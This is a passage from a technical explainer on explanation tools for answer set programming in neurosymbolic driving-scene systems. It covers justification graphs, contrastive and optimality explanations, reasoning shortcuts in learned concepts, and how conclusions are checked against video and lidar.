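s(CASP) takes little extra time to print justifications. The heart-failure program encodes about 80 pages of medical rules, and the query about one drug took 0.34 seconds without a justification and at most 15% longer with one. xclingo took nearly two minutes on the same query because it processed all 1,024 of the program's answer sets, while s(CASP) computed only the part of one answer set needed for the query. But s(CASP) does not accept choice rules or weak constraints, so using it with most of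 the programs described so far would require rewriting them.

A single answer set can also have a huge number of justifications. Cabalar and Muñiz give the example of a line of firing squads, in which each captain gives the signal on hearing a shot from either of two riflemen in the squad before. Each squad doubles the number of possible justifications for the prisoner's death, so ten squads give 1,024. The same problem would arise in a driving program that could establish in two ways that one object is nearer than another, say from the boxes and from a distance sensor. The user can ask for one justification, several or all, but one alone may not show that the conclusion had independent support.

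*Explanations for Answer Set Programming* (Alviano, Trieu and colleagues, 2023) presents a third tool, xASP2, which distinguishes between what follows from the facts and what the solver had to assume. It begins with the atoms that are false in any case. In the car example, these include `seen(t13)`, because no detection matches track 13. It then looks for the smallest set of further atoms it must assume false to derive the whole answer set. Here it only needs to assume that `missed(t13)` is false, and the graph for `hidden(t13,t12)` would mark this as an assumption.

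This makes the guess easy to spot, but whether it works depends on how the programmer wrote the rules. If a choice rule required the solver to pick either "hidden" or "missed", xASP2 would show "hidden" as following from that rule and "missed" as false because the solver had already made its one pick. The graph would contain no assumptions, even though the facts still wouldn't determine which one is correct.

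Alviano and colleagues tested xASP2 on a commercial program with 420 rules and 651 facts, which had two answer sets where its developers expected one. They asked why one unexpected atom was true, and in about 15 seconds the tool returned a graph with 65 nodes, which involved only 30 of the rules and 11 of the facts. Narrowing the program down this far greatly helps a programmer looking for a mistake, but 65 nodes is still a lot to read for someone who wants to know where a car went.

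### Why this rather than that?

People who ask for an explanation often have a particular alternative in mind. Someone who asks why the program concluded that the car is behind the bus may have expected it to conclude that the car had left the picture. They already accept that the detector lost the car, so most of the justification doesn't help them. They need to know what rules out the car having left the picture.

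Eiter, Geibinger and colleagues (2023), in *A Logic-based Approach to Contrastive Explainability for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, developed a method for such questions using CLEVR, the collection of computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. The user names the answer they expected, which specialists call the *foil*. The program then looks for the smallest change to the scene that would have produced the foil. If $T$ stands for the rules, $Q$ for the question and $F$ for the foil, it looks for a changed scene $E$ such that

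$$E \wedge T \wedge Q \models F$$

This is abduction again, except that the outcome to be explained, the foil, did not happen. The changed scene may have objects added, removed or moved, or given a different size, colour, material or shape. Each kind of change has a weight, and the solver minimises the total. In ASP, choice rules generate the changes, a constraint eliminates any scene that doesn't lead to the foil, and weak constraints add up the weights. In the published code, for example, the weight for changing an object's colour is 5.

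One example scene contains six objects, and the question is whether there are as many rubber objects to the left of the cube as there are metal cylinders. There is one of each, so the answer is yes. Suppose the user expected no. One of the smallest changes that would produce that answer is to move the cube 50 pixels to the left, from position 150 to position 100. The only rubber object to the left of the cube was a brown cylinder at position 145, which is now to its right. The counts become 0 and 1, so the answer changes to no. The user learns that the answer depends on which side of the cube the brown cylinder is on, without following all nine steps of the calculation.

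The 50-pixel move is much larger than was needed to change the answer, since the cylinder is only 5 pixels left of the cube. Eiter and colleagues let objects move only in fixed steps, and 50 pixels is presumably one step.

In a test on 5,000 questions, the foil was any answer other than the actual one. Most explanations needed only one or two changes, and none needed more than five. An explanation took 6.4 seconds on average, but the slowest took more than five minutes. Such delays would be acceptable for an investigation after an accident, but not for a passenger who wants to know at once why the car is braking.

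The same method can help find errors in the detector. When the system answers a question wrongly, a programmer can use the correct answer as the foil. In one picture, the system counted no brown cubes when there was one, and the explanation identified a small brown rubber cube that the detector had got wrong.

Another variant does not need the correct answer. It allows changes only to attributes that the detector reported with low confidence. If such a change would alter the answer, a person should look at the picture. Eiter and colleagues tried this on two scenes, each with a blurred object. In one, the object was irrelevant to the question, and the program returned no explanation. In the other, the question was how many green cubes there were, and the program showed that the answer would change if the blurred object had a different colour. In driving, a similar check could show whether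 a pedestrian detected with low confidence affects the decision to go.

For the car and the bus, the foil might be "the car left the picture". Under the offline system's border rule, a contrastive explanation could be as short as "the program would have allowed that conclusion if the car's box had reached the edge of the picture".

Sometimes a rule, rather than a fact about the scene, prevents the alternative conclusion. The survey covers a more general form of contrastive explanation, which changes the program as little as possible by removing rules or adding facts from a list the user permits. In the cyclist program, suppose someone asks why the cyclist is behind the car rather than behind the pedestrian. Without the constraint that the hiding object must be nearer to the camera, the program would also have allowed the pedestrian as the hiding object. The explanation would identify that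 constraint, and the user could then ask whether the pedestrian's distance measurement was missing.

A short explanation of this kind may still describe an odd scene. The solver changes a list of objects, not a picture, and the penalty for moving a cube doesn't ensure that the cube will fit in its new place. In traffic, the change with the lowest penalty might put a car halfway inside a building unless further rules forbid it.

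### Why was this hypothesis ranked best?

The hidden-car program allows two hypotheses, and a system that has to act needs one. Suppose it uses the offline system's weights, which charge 1 for hiding and 10 for a detector failure of one frame:

```
:~ hidden(T,U). [1,T,U]
:~ missed(T).   [10,T]
```

The solver now returns "hidden", but a user can't learn why from the justification. A weak constraint has no conclusion, so it can't support any atom and never appears in a support graph.

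Eiter and colleagues write in their survey that no current method is made for explaining why an answer set is optimal. It is the only one of the six main questions they discuss that has no method of its own. The tools are also poorly equipped for it:

| Tool | Main use | Choice rules | Weak constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| s(CASP) | justifying an atom | no | no |
| xclingo | justifying an atom | yes | no |
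| xASP2 | justifying an atom | yes | no |
| DWASP | finding conflicting rules | yes | yes |

Of the eight tools the survey compares, only DWASP supports weak constraints, and it is a debugger for programmers. This is a serious gap for explaining scenes, because systems such as the one by Suchan and colleagues choose among interpretations by comparing their penalties.

The survey suggests an indirect route, which is to demand a better answer and explain why there is none. The returned hypothesis costs 1, so we add a constraint that eliminates every answer set costing 1 or more:

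```
:- #sum{ 1,T,U : hidden(T,U) ; 10,T : missed(T) } >= 1.
```

The program now has no answer sets. The car is lost, so the rules require it to be either hidden, with a penalty of 1, or missed, with a penalty of 10, and the new constraint forbids both. In English, the explanation is that a lost car must be accounted for, and the lowest penalty for doing so is 1.

That is correct, but it doesn't tell the user what was wrong with the rival. For that, we can require the rival and allow it to cost no more than the winner:

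```
:- not missed(t13).
:- #sum{ 1,T,U : hidden(T,U) ; 10,T : missed(T) } > 1.
```

Again there is no answer set, but now the limit of 1 conflicts with the penalty of 10 for a detector failure. The user learns that the program allowed for a detector failure but gave it a penalty ten times as large.

The difference becomes larger with more objects. Suppose three cars are lost in the same frame and the solver explains each as hidden, for a total of 3. To show that no answer costs less than 3, an explanation has to mention all three cars, since dropping any of them would make a total of 2 possible. To show that a detector failure for the first car can't cost 3 or less, it needs to mention only that car. Naming a rival therefore gives a shorter explanation as well as a more useful one. (In a program with priority levels, "cheaper" means cheaper at the highest level where the two answers differ,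 so the added constraint has to be longer.)

*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) combines the two demands in a method for scheduling problems, which it expresses as numerical optimization rather than ASP. A student might ask why a degree plan recommends a course on cybersecurity instead of one on computational finance. The method turns the question into a constraint, requires a better plan that satisfies it, and extracts a smallest set of constraints that makes such a plan impossible. It arranges these constraints in a graph that shows how they are related, and a large language model turns the graph into text.

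The language model gave more of the relevant reasons and made fewer mistakes with the graph than without it. Lera-Leri and colleagues warn that a language model working alone may state that an alternative is impossible when it isn't. Computing the explanation was also faster than solving the original problem in most cases. The same approach should work for scenes, but they tested it only on project schedules and degree plans.

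Showing that no hypothesis is better also doesn't rule out a tie. To check for one, we can forbid the returned hypothesis and search for another with the same cost. With penalties of 1 and 10, no answer set remains, so hiding is the only optimum. But the online system's printed cost rules assign no penalty to either event, so under those rules alone the check would also return the detector failure. The only reason for giving one explanation over the other would then be that the solver happened to return it.

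Many answer sets can tie as optimal, as 457 do for the scene from *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. According to the survey, no current method can explain why a program has so many answer sets, or why an atom appears in a particular group of them. The closest tool, fasp, lists the atoms that occur in some answer sets but not all. The user can require or forbid one of these atoms and see which answer sets remain. For the film scene, this would at least show which events the program leaves undetermined.

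### Why is there no consistent interpretation?

Sometimes a program has no answer set to begin with. Suppose a car turns into a driveway in the middle of the picture, and the program contains these rules:

```
1 { hidden(T) ; left(T) } 1 :- lost(T).   % rule 1
:- hidden(T), not can_be_hidden(T).       % rule 2
:- left(T), not at_border(T).             % rule 3
:- left(T), seen(T).                      % rule 4
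```

The tracker has lost the car. Rule 1 requires an explanation, but rule 2 excludes hiding because nothing overlaps the car, and rule 3 excludes leaving the picture because the car is far from the border. The solver reports only that the program is unsatisfiable, which is little help if the program has hundreds of rules.

A *minimal unsatisfiable set* is a group of rules that can't all hold together, although they could if any one of them were removed. Here it consists of rules 1, 2 and 3:

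| Rule removed | What the program then allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | The car stays lost, without an explanation |
| 2 | The car is hidden, although nothing could be hiding it |
| 3 | The car leaves from the middle of the picture |

Removing rule 4 changes nothing, so it isn't part of the set. DWASP uses such sets to show programmers where to look.

Finding contradictory groups of rules is harder in ASP than in classical logic, where adding rules never removes a contradiction. In ASP, the constraint `:- not explained(car)` has no answer set on its own, but adding the fact `explained(car)` gives it one. A group of rules may therefore look contradictory only because the search has left out the rule that would resolve the problem. Researchers have adapted the definition of a contradictory group to account for this.

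The fault in the driveway example is that the programmer never thought of cars turning off the road; none of the three rules is wrong. A minimal unsatisfiable set can contain only rules that are already in the program, so it can show where the conflict is but can't include the missing hypothesis.

The offline system avoids the problem by including "no explanation" among its options, with a penalty of 1,000. It therefore returns an answer for the driveway too, and a reader who sees "no explanation" knows that something is missing. But to find out why the solver had to pick an option with such a high penalty, the reader has to ask about penalties, which the tools are worst at explaining.

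Better explanations of inconsistency would help with most of the other questions too. Eiter and colleagues point out that one can explain why an atom is in an answer set by holding the other atoms fixed, forbidding this one and explaining why no answer set remains. The tool UCOREXPLAIN already uses this idea. But nobody has settled how to show a set of conflicting rules to someone who doesn't program.

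The survey uses map colouring to illustrate the difficulty. If four countries all border one another, three colours are not enough, and most people would accept this explanation at once. A solver could instead return a long list of individual borders and colouring rules. Getting from that list to the explanation about four countries is still an open problem.

### Do people understand these explanations better when they are simpler?

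A shorter explanation is not necessarily easier to understand. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tested this with 99 people in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, the full version of a study whose first results they reported in 2025. Participants had to work out how an ASP program classified made-up flowers, mushrooms and cacti, for example whether a cactus grows slowly. For each kind, they saw two examples with explanations from xclingo, then classified six new cases without explanations.

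Saribatur and colleagues simplified the explanations in two ways. *Removal* drops a detail that is the same in every case. If all the flowers have spiky leaves, spikiness doesn't help to tell them apart. *Clustering* merges details that lead to the same result. If flowers in water and flowers in mud both count as needing water, the explanation gives the habitat as "water or mud". One group saw the full explanations, a second saw them with clustering, a third with removal, and a fourth with both.

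People who saw clustered explanations, with or without removal, classified new cases more accurately than people who saw full explanations. Removal alone made no significant difference to accuracy. People who saw explanations with both clustering and removal answered faster than those who saw full or only clustered explanations. Saribatur and colleagues conclude that clustering helps understanding and removal saves effort.

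The evidence for this is fairly thin. The overall effect on accuracy only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and the groups were very uneven, with 15 people in the removal group and 44 in the combined one. The gain in speed comes from the combined group. Removal alone showed no significant gain, perhaps because that group was so small.

Participants did not notice the benefit. Neither their confidence nor their ratings of the explanations' usefulness differed significantly between the groups. Asking users whether they like an explanation may therefore be a poor way to tell whether it helps them. Participants were also better at recognising cases that met the rule (82% correct) than cases that did not (70%). This could matter for driving, where someone checking an explanation needs to notice when a condition fails.

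Simplifying is also risky, because a detail that is irrelevant in the chosen set of cases may matter in others. If every flower in the set is spiky, the shortened rule omits spikes and would misclassify a flower without them. Similarly, if the overlapping object is always the nearer one in a set of traffic scenes, simplifying would delete "the bus is nearer to the camera" from the explanation. A reader would then wrongly conclude that any overlapping object can hide a car, including one behind the car.

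Participants in the study read tables of attributes that were always correct, so they never had to compare an explanation with a picture or notice a detector's mistake. Eiter and colleagues' explanations do concern pictures, from CLEVR, but the researchers judged for themselves whether samples made intuitive sense and left user studies to future work. To test explanations of driving scenes, researchers could show people the video along with the explanation, include some cases in which the car was never behind the bus, and count how many of these cases people catch.

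## What can these explanations not tell us?

A reader can check every step of the justification for the hidden car and still believe something false. The facts it starts from may be wrong or incomplete, and the program may have no way to represent what happened. The network may also have learned to apply a label such as "pedestrian" to something other than pedestrians. Even if the account of the scene is correct, the car may have braked for another reason.

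### Why the network reported a bus

Suppose a billboard shows a life-sized photograph of a bus, and the detector reports a bus with a confidence of 0.99. When the tracker loses a car nearby, the program may place the car behind this bus. The justification ends in `det(d1,bus,99)`, as it would for a real bus.

To find out why the network reported a bus, an engineer needs to look inside it. One tool for this is a *saliency map*, which colours each pixel by how strongly it affects a score, such as how much the "bus" score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. A map of the billboard might highlight the printed windows and nothing on the road below, which would suggest that the network doesn't need to see a bus standing on a road. But a map shows only where the evidence is. If it highlights a row of windows, the network may be responding to their shape, their spacing or the colour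 around them. A missed cyclist is harder to explain because the network drew no box around her. The engineer would already need to know where she was to investigate what kept the "cyclist" score low there.

*Concept-based* methods attach names to part of the network's calculation. In one common design, the network first predicts properties that people can name, such as "red light" or "obstacle ahead", and then computes its answer from them. This adds readable steps before the answer, but it doesn't explain why the network reported an obstacle. The named properties may also be wrong or incomplete. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) includes results for a model of this kind on BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam pictures labelled with the safe actions and with 21 yes-or-no concepts. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 70.8 out of 100 for actions but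 62.1 for concepts. The model also used unnamed concepts that it had formed during training, so part of each decision had no readable reason.

### When the detector misses someone

Suppose a car is about to turn across a pedestrian crossing at night, and the detector misses a man in dark clothes. The program contains the rule `go :- not occupied(crossing)`. An explanation in the style of s(CASP) would be that the car may go because there is no evidence that the crossing is occupied. This is literally correct, but a passenger could easily take it to mean that the crossing is empty.

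A tool that marks assumptions wouldn't help here. No rule can derive `occupied(crossing)` from the facts for this frame, so xASP2, as Eiter and colleagues describe it, would treat the atom as false regardless and wouldn't mark it as an assumption.

How much the missing detection is worth depends on the detector. Suppose someone is on the crossing in 10% of frames, and the detector never gives false alarms. If it finds 90% of pedestrians by day, the chance that someone is there when it reports nobody is

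$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 1.1\%$$

If the detector finds only 60% at night, the chance rises to about 4.3%. The explanation is the same in both cases, so it would be more useful if it included the detector's miss rate for the current conditions.

The more thorough remedy is to drop the closed-world assumption where it is dangerous, as the minus-sign rule for a free lane does. The program then needs positive evidence that the crossing is empty, for example from a second network that labels the pixels showing bare road. That network could mistake the man's dark coat for road, but the car would go only if both networks made a mistake.

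This requirement also makes the car more hesitant. If the crossing consists of 20 patches and the second network confirms each empty patch 98% of the time, the probability that it confirms all 20 is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, assuming independent errors. The car would then wait at an empty crossing in about a third of frames. A programmer can relax the requirement, for example by accepting a patch that the network confirmed a moment ago, but every relaxation brings back some of the risk.

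For places that the camera can't see at all, a choice rule can keep both possibilities open:

```
1 { occupied(P) ; -occupied(P) } 1 :- patch(P), not observed(P).
```

The program acts only on conclusions that hold in every answer set. Each unobserved patch doubles the number of answer sets. A solver can find these conclusions without listing every answer set, but few of them are useful. For every parked van, some answer set includes a child about to step out from behind it. A car that treated all these possibilities as equally serious would hardly move in a city, so the programmer has to add probabilities or limits on speed.

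### Events that the program has no word for

If a woman walks up to a parked car and gets in, her track stops and her predicted box overlaps the car's. In the online system by Suchan and colleagues, this meets the printed conditions for `hides_behind`, so the program can report that she went behind the car. When the car drives away with her in it, `hidden_by` still holds, because no event has ended it. No step in the justification is faulty, but the program has no event for getting into a car, and hiding was the closest event it had.

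The offline system's "no explanation" option wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the solver uses it only when nothing cheaper fits, and here hiding does.

A programmer could add a `gets_into` event, but its conditions would be almost the same as those for hiding. To tell the two apart, the program would need another observation, such as an open car door, which most detectors have no class for. Adding an event to the rules may therefore require labelling new pictures and retraining the detector.

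Another approach is to pass a question to a large language model when the logic solver finds no answer. *From Scene Graphs to Answers* (2026) describes a system that does this for questions about driving scenes, giving the model the question and the relevant facts. A language model has a far larger vocabulary than the rules, but its answer comes without a derivation. The system also uses the model only when the solver returns nothing. If asked where the woman is, a solver that contained the hiding event would answer "behind the car", and the language model would never receive the question. The experiments used correct descriptions of the objects instead of a detector's output, so they don't show how the system copes with an object that the detector mislabelled or missed.

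### When "pedestrian" does not mean pedestrian

So far the labels have at least had their ordinary meanings. They may not if the network learned them through the rules, from examples labelled only with the final answer. The result can be a *reasoning shortcut*, as when DeepObjectLog got correct sums from wrong digits: the answers are right, but the network has learned the wrong meaning for a concept. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate this with two rules:

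```
stop :- pedestrian.
stop :- red_light.
```

Suppose the training pictures are labelled only "stop" or "go", and the network learns to swap the two concepts:

| In the picture | Correct network | Swapped network | Conclusion from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | neither | go |
| pedestrian | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| red light | red light | pedestrian | stop |
| both | both | both | stop |

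The last column is right in every row, so training does not favor the correct network over the swapped one. More pictures wouldn't help, because the table already covers every combination. But when the swapped network stops for a pedestrian, the explanation given is a red light.

The mistake becomes dangerous when somebody reuses the network with other rules. Marconato and colleagues imagine an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, which changes the second rule to `stop :- red_light, not emergency`. With the swapped network, the ambulance in an emergency stops at red lights and drives on when a pedestrian is in the road. This can't be tested safely on real streets, so *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) provides SDD-OIA, a set of computer-generated traffic scenes.

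Swapping is only one of many possible shortcuts. Let $g$ be the true situation in a picture, $\alpha(g)$ what the network reports, and $\beta$ the conclusion that the rules draw from a report. The number of shortcuts is then the number of mappings $\alpha$ that always lead to the right conclusion, minus one for the correct mapping:

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g\} - 1$$

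In the example, "neither" must be reported as "neither", because that is the only report that lets the car go. Each of the other three situations can be reported as any of the three that stop the car, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, 26 of them wrong. If people also label the concepts in pictures that show only a pedestrian, 9 mappings remain. Labelling pictures that show only a red light as well leaves 3, and labelling those that show both leaves 1. Ruling out every shortcut in this example therefore requires labels for every combination that stops the car. With 21 concepts, there can be up to two million combinations.

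Restricting the network often takes less work. If its "red light" output can depend only on the traffic lights and its "pedestrian" output only on the people, only the correct mapping is possible. But this first requires something that can find the lights and the people, such as a detector trained on labelled boxes.

### How often networks learn the wrong meaning

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* trained DeepProbLog and two other systems on sums of two handwritten digits, using training data that contained every combination of digits. Among the models that were nearly perfect at the sums, between 83% and 100% had learned a shortcut, depending on the system. None had learned one when the network processed each digit separately.

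On BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog trained only on the correct actions scored 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. A developer who chose the model with the better action score would therefore get the worse explanations. Not all of the missing points are due to shortcuts, since the concept score is far from perfect even with concept labels. Some of those labels are poor. In many pictures where a left turn is safe, the concepts needed to conclude this are marked as absent.

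In the playing-card tasks of Rader and Russo, how accurately the network learns to name cards depends heavily on the rules. In the version described earlier, every card has a different value, and the network named 98% of the cards correctly after training on two-card totals. In a second version, a card's value is its rank times a number for its suit, so the 3 of clubs (3 × 2) and the 2 of spades (2 × 3) are both worth 6. The system still got 98% of the two-card totals right, but it named only 67% of the cards correctly.

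A rough calculation predicts this figure. The 52 cards have only 34 different values under the second rule, and the totals can't be used to tell cards of equal value apart. In each group of such cards, the network gets one name right if it gives them all the same name from the group, and one right on average if it shuffles the names at random. That makes 34 out of 52, or 65%. The accuracy on card names also settled at very different levels across the five training runs, while the accuracy on totals was nearly the same.

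### Which rules fix the meanings?

It would help to know before training whether a set of rules leaves room for shortcuts. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, turn this into a problem that an ASP solver can check. In their simplest example, a network has four outputs, n0 to n3, which should stand for the digits 0 to 3. The rules say only that n0 and n3 add up to 3, and that n1 and n2 do too. With slightly different names, the program is:

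```
output(n0;n1;n2;n3).   digit(0..3).

1 { means(N,D) : digit(D) }  1 :- output(N).
1 { means(N,D) : output(N) } 1 :- digit(D).

:- means(n0,A), means(n3,B), A+B != 3.
:- means(n1,A), means(n2,B), A+B != 3.

:- means(n0,0), means(n1,1), means(n2,2), means(n3,3).
```

The two choice rules pair each output with exactly one digit. The next two lines are the rules of the task, and the last line forbids the intended meaning, so any remaining answer set is a shortcut. The solver finds seven shortcuts. For example, n1 can mean 2 and n2 can mean 1. Two labels are enough to exclude them all. If n0 is labelled 0, n3 must mean 3, and labelling n1 as 1 then determines the remaining meanings.

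Takemura and colleagues prove a necessary but not sufficient condition for the meanings to be unique: if each output stands for a different concept, swapping any two concepts has to break a rule. For example, a network might have to learn the colours of a traffic light only from the rules that amber follows green, red follows amber and green follows red. Swapping two colours breaks a rule, but every rule still holds if the network calls green "amber", amber "red" and red "green". One labelled picture would fix this. There is still no general test that is both necessary and sufficient, other than having a solver search for alternative meanings, and in the worst case that search is very hard (the problem is coNP-complete).

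On eight standard tasks, each search took about half a second or less. When every output had to stand for a different concept, two digit tasks had no shortcuts and two had one each. For the driving tasks BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA, the search stopped at its limit of 10,000. The checks on the driving tasks used only a few made-up examples, and more examples could exclude some of the mappings. Takemura and colleagues also tried removing the shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one output at a time. For BDD-OIA, they had to fix all 21 outputs, so the rules did not make any label unnecessary.

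They report that the same procedure did not succeed on SDD-OIA within 100 steps. This is puzzling because the procedure, as printed, fixes a different output at each step, so it should finish after 21 steps at most. Their encoding may differ from the printed description.

Takemura and colleagues analyse shortcuts through symmetries, which are ways of renaming the concepts that turn every valid mapping into another valid one, like the rotation of the three colours. In a follow-up, *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) points out that their definition applies a single renaming to all outputs. This can't work as stated for four of the eight tasks, including both driving tasks. In a picture of coloured shapes, for instance, "red" and "cube" come from separate lists of values, so a single renaming can't cover both. Xu doesn't say that the published counts are wrong, but Takemura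 and colleagues don't print the encoding behind them, so it is hard to know what the counts for these four tasks mean.

Xu also compared the shortcuts that rules allow with those that networks learn. In models trained on digit arithmetic, 94 right answers came from wrong digits. All were products with zero, where the other digit doesn't affect the answer. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved as zero had, all such errors occurred in products with 7 instead. The rules also allowed shortcuts for twelve other answers that the network could have learned, but none appeared. A large number of possible shortcuts is therefore a warning about the rules, but a particular network still needs testing to find out whether it has learned one.

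### When this is less of a problem

Suchan and colleagues' system uses a detector that learned "car" and "pedestrian" from boxes that people labelled, and the rules never change the network. The detector can't swap the two classes without getting the labels wrong, so shortcuts of this kind are much less of a concern. The CLEVR pipeline of Eiter and colleagues also trains its detector separately. The risk is greatest in systems such as DeepProbLog, NeurASP and DeepObjectLog when they learn concepts from final answers alone. The risk can also return if someone uses the rules to train a well-trained detector further.

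Training on labelled boxes doesn't guarantee that a detector's labels mean the right thing in every setting. If nearly all the buses in the training pictures stand at bus stops, the detector may rely on the bus stop. But anyone with labelled pictures of buses elsewhere can measure this error directly.

When labels are scarce, even a few can help a lot. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) have the network turn each picture into a list of numbers and compare it with the average list for the labelled examples of each concept. A closer match makes the concept more probable. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4% to 96% on a digit task that is prone to shortcuts. Driving pictures are harder, and in the overview by Marconato and colleagues, neither this method nor full concept labels remove every shortcut on BDD-OIA.

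Even without concept labels, a developer can train several networks to the same accuracy and compare their concepts. If one network detects a pedestrian where another detects a red light, the rules do not determine what those concepts mean, and an explanation that uses either word deserves little trust. Agreement is weaker evidence that the concepts are right, since all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

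### Did the car act on the conclusion?

A separate neural network might brake because of the brake lights ahead while the logic program reports a hidden cyclist. The report may be correct, but it doesn't explain why the network braked.

For the program's account to explain the braking faithfully, its conclusion must reach the *planner*, the part of the software that chooses the car's movements, before the planner gives the command to brake. The command must also depend on that conclusion, and the account must show the rules and facts the program used at that moment, in wording that keeps their meaning. Timing alone can rule an explanation out. With 50 tracks, Suchan and colleagues' program needs about half a second per frame, so an emergency brake that reacts to a frame within a tenth of a second can't have used the program's conclusion about that frame.

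An investigator can test whether the command to brake depends on the conclusion `hidden(cyclist,car)` by replaying the recording without it. If the planner no longer brakes, the conclusion made a difference. If it still brakes, there may have been two sufficient reasons, such as the hidden cyclist and a red light. Removing either one alone would then change nothing, so the investigator also has to remove both and put them back one at a time.

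An explanation can accurately reflect what the program used and still be false about the scene. When the network with the swapped concepts stops for a pedestrian, the explanation is "because there is a red light". That is the reason the program used, but the light is green. An investigator therefore has to check the explanation against what was on the road as well as against the software.

The most direct way to make an explanation faithful is to use rules to choose the action. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) points out that traditional rule-based planners already do this. They check which safety constraints apply, compare possible manoeuvres and select a path, so a record of these steps is the reason for the choice. The drawback is that the planner cannot properly handle situations its rules don't cover.

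*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* uses such records to train a neural network that both writes reasons and plans the path. With three cameras, training on detailed reasons cut the planned path's average error over three seconds from 0.47 to 0.26. The records are faithful to the planner that produced them, but the trained network could still write one reason and choose its path for another. The smaller error doesn't rule that out.

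## How are a program's conclusions checked against the camera and other sensors?

To check a program's conclusion that a car went behind a bus, an investigator has to trace it back to the video. They can also use evidence the program did not have, such as later frames, another sensor's measurements or the judgement of people who watch the recording.

### From an atom back to the pixels

The online system's answer for the car and the bus is `occurs_at(hides_behind(trk_13,trk_12),235)`. We can trace it through the facts Suchan and colleagues print for this frame, first to the car's halted track, then to the bus's track, which the car's predicted box overlaps, and finally to `det_1`, the bus detected in image columns 8 to 1000 and rows 305 to 638.

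Anyone with the video can open frame 235 and see whether that rectangle contains a bus or a picture of one. The place where the tracker expected the car, columns 904 to 1085 and rows 473 to 581, is also worth checking. The bus's box ends at column 1000, so if the prediction is right, 85 of the car's 181 columns should be visible to the right of the bus. The detector found nothing there, and the nearest pedestrian's box begins at column 1114. If half a car is visible in that patch, the detector missed a partly hidden car. If the patch shows only road, the prediction was off and the car may already be fully hidden, but the program gives the same answer in both cases.

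To make this possible for any conclusion, a system has to store more than its answers:

| What to store | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Camera, frame number and time | Detection numbers such as `det_1` mean nothing without them |
| Class, score and box of each detection | They lead to the right pixels |
| Detections below the cut-off | A weak "car" beside the bus would suggest that the car was still visible |
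| Each track's predicted box and last matched detection | They show how old the evidence for a position is |
| Versions of the detector, tracker and rules, with all thresholds | Without them, nobody can repeat the run |
| Raw images and distance measurements | Someone can run a different detector on them |

A full record can also show that an explanation is out of date. In a motorway scene, the program attributes the loss of car 9 at frame 69 to missing detections. Suchan and colleagues print all the boxes for the scene ten frames later, when the track is still halted. The predicted box for car 9 (54 by 41 pixels) then lies inside the box of a detected car (215 by 138 pixels), which reaches much lower in the picture, so that car is probably nearer. The most likely reason for the missing detection is now that the nearer car is blocking the camera's view of car 9. But the program chooses an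 event only when a track halts or resumes, so the recorded reason is still a detector failure.

Raw data takes up most of the storage. A 1280 by 720 camera recording 30 frames per second produces about 300 gigabytes an hour before compression, while the facts for a frame take a few kilobytes. A vehicle could keep all the facts and save the full recording only from around the time of a collision, hard braking or the loss of a tracked object near its path.

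### Does the car come back where it should?

If a car is behind another one, it should reappear, and we can estimate when and where from its earlier motion. The program placed car 41 behind car 3 at frame 179, and the forecast was that car 41 would reappear at frame 202 with the top left corner of its box near pixel (738, 495). That corner was at (631, 471) when the car disappeared, so the forecast is based on a steady motion of 4.7 pixels right and 1.0 pixels down per frame.

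Car 3 has to move too. At frame 179, its box covers columns 660 to 794, and the forecast box for car 41 covers columns 738 to 778. For car 41 to start emerging on the right at frame 202, car 3's right edge must by then be to the left of column 778. For the whole car to be in view, it must be to the left of column 738. An investigator therefore has to check where car 3 is before counting a missing reappearance against the forecast:

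| What the video shows around frame 202 | What it means for the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| A car that looks like car 41 comes out at the edge of car 3, near the forecast position | Supports it |
| Car 3 has moved away, and the road behind it is empty | Refutes it, or car 41 turned off while out of view |
| Car 41 was in plain view soon after frame 179 | The detector missed it |
| Car 3 still covers the forecast position | Nothing yet |

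How near is near enough? Car 41's box is only 40 pixels wide. If it is $s$ pixels too far left or right and otherwise correct, its IoU with the true box is

$$\frac{40-s}{40+s}$$

This stays above 0.5 only while $s$ is at most 13 pixels. Over 23 frames, that allows a speed error of about 0.6 pixels per frame, or 12%. Gentle braking behind the other car would cause a larger error. The permitted error should therefore grow with the time out of view, and the investigator should set it before looking at the result.

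A successful forecast also doesn't show that the car was hidden. If the detector had missed a visible car for 23 frames, the car would still reappear near the forecast position, because the forecast uses only its earlier motion. The timing of the reappearance is better evidence. A hidden car reappears when the other car stops covering it, whereas a detector failure can end at any frame. A long gap also makes a detector failure less likely. If the detector finds a visible car in 80% of frames and its errors are independent, it will miss the car five times in a row with a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. In practice the errors are not independent, since glare that causes a miss in one frame is usually still there in the next.

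Suchan and colleagues published this forecast in 2019 and again in 2020. They write that the car reappears in front of the vehicle but give no frame or position for its return, so readers can't tell how accurate the forecast was.

### What a second sensor can add

Lidar measures distance by timing how long a laser pulse takes to come back from an object. It can't detect a car that a bus covers completely, because the pulses stop at the bus. But it can help to distinguish between the possible reasons for a missing detection. Suppose the car was 20 metres away when the camera lost it and should still be at about that distance. The lidar then measures the distance in the direction of the car's predicted box:

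| Distance measured | What is there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 12 metres | Something nearer blocks the view | The car may be hidden |
| 20 metres | Something stands where the car should be | The detector probably missed the car |
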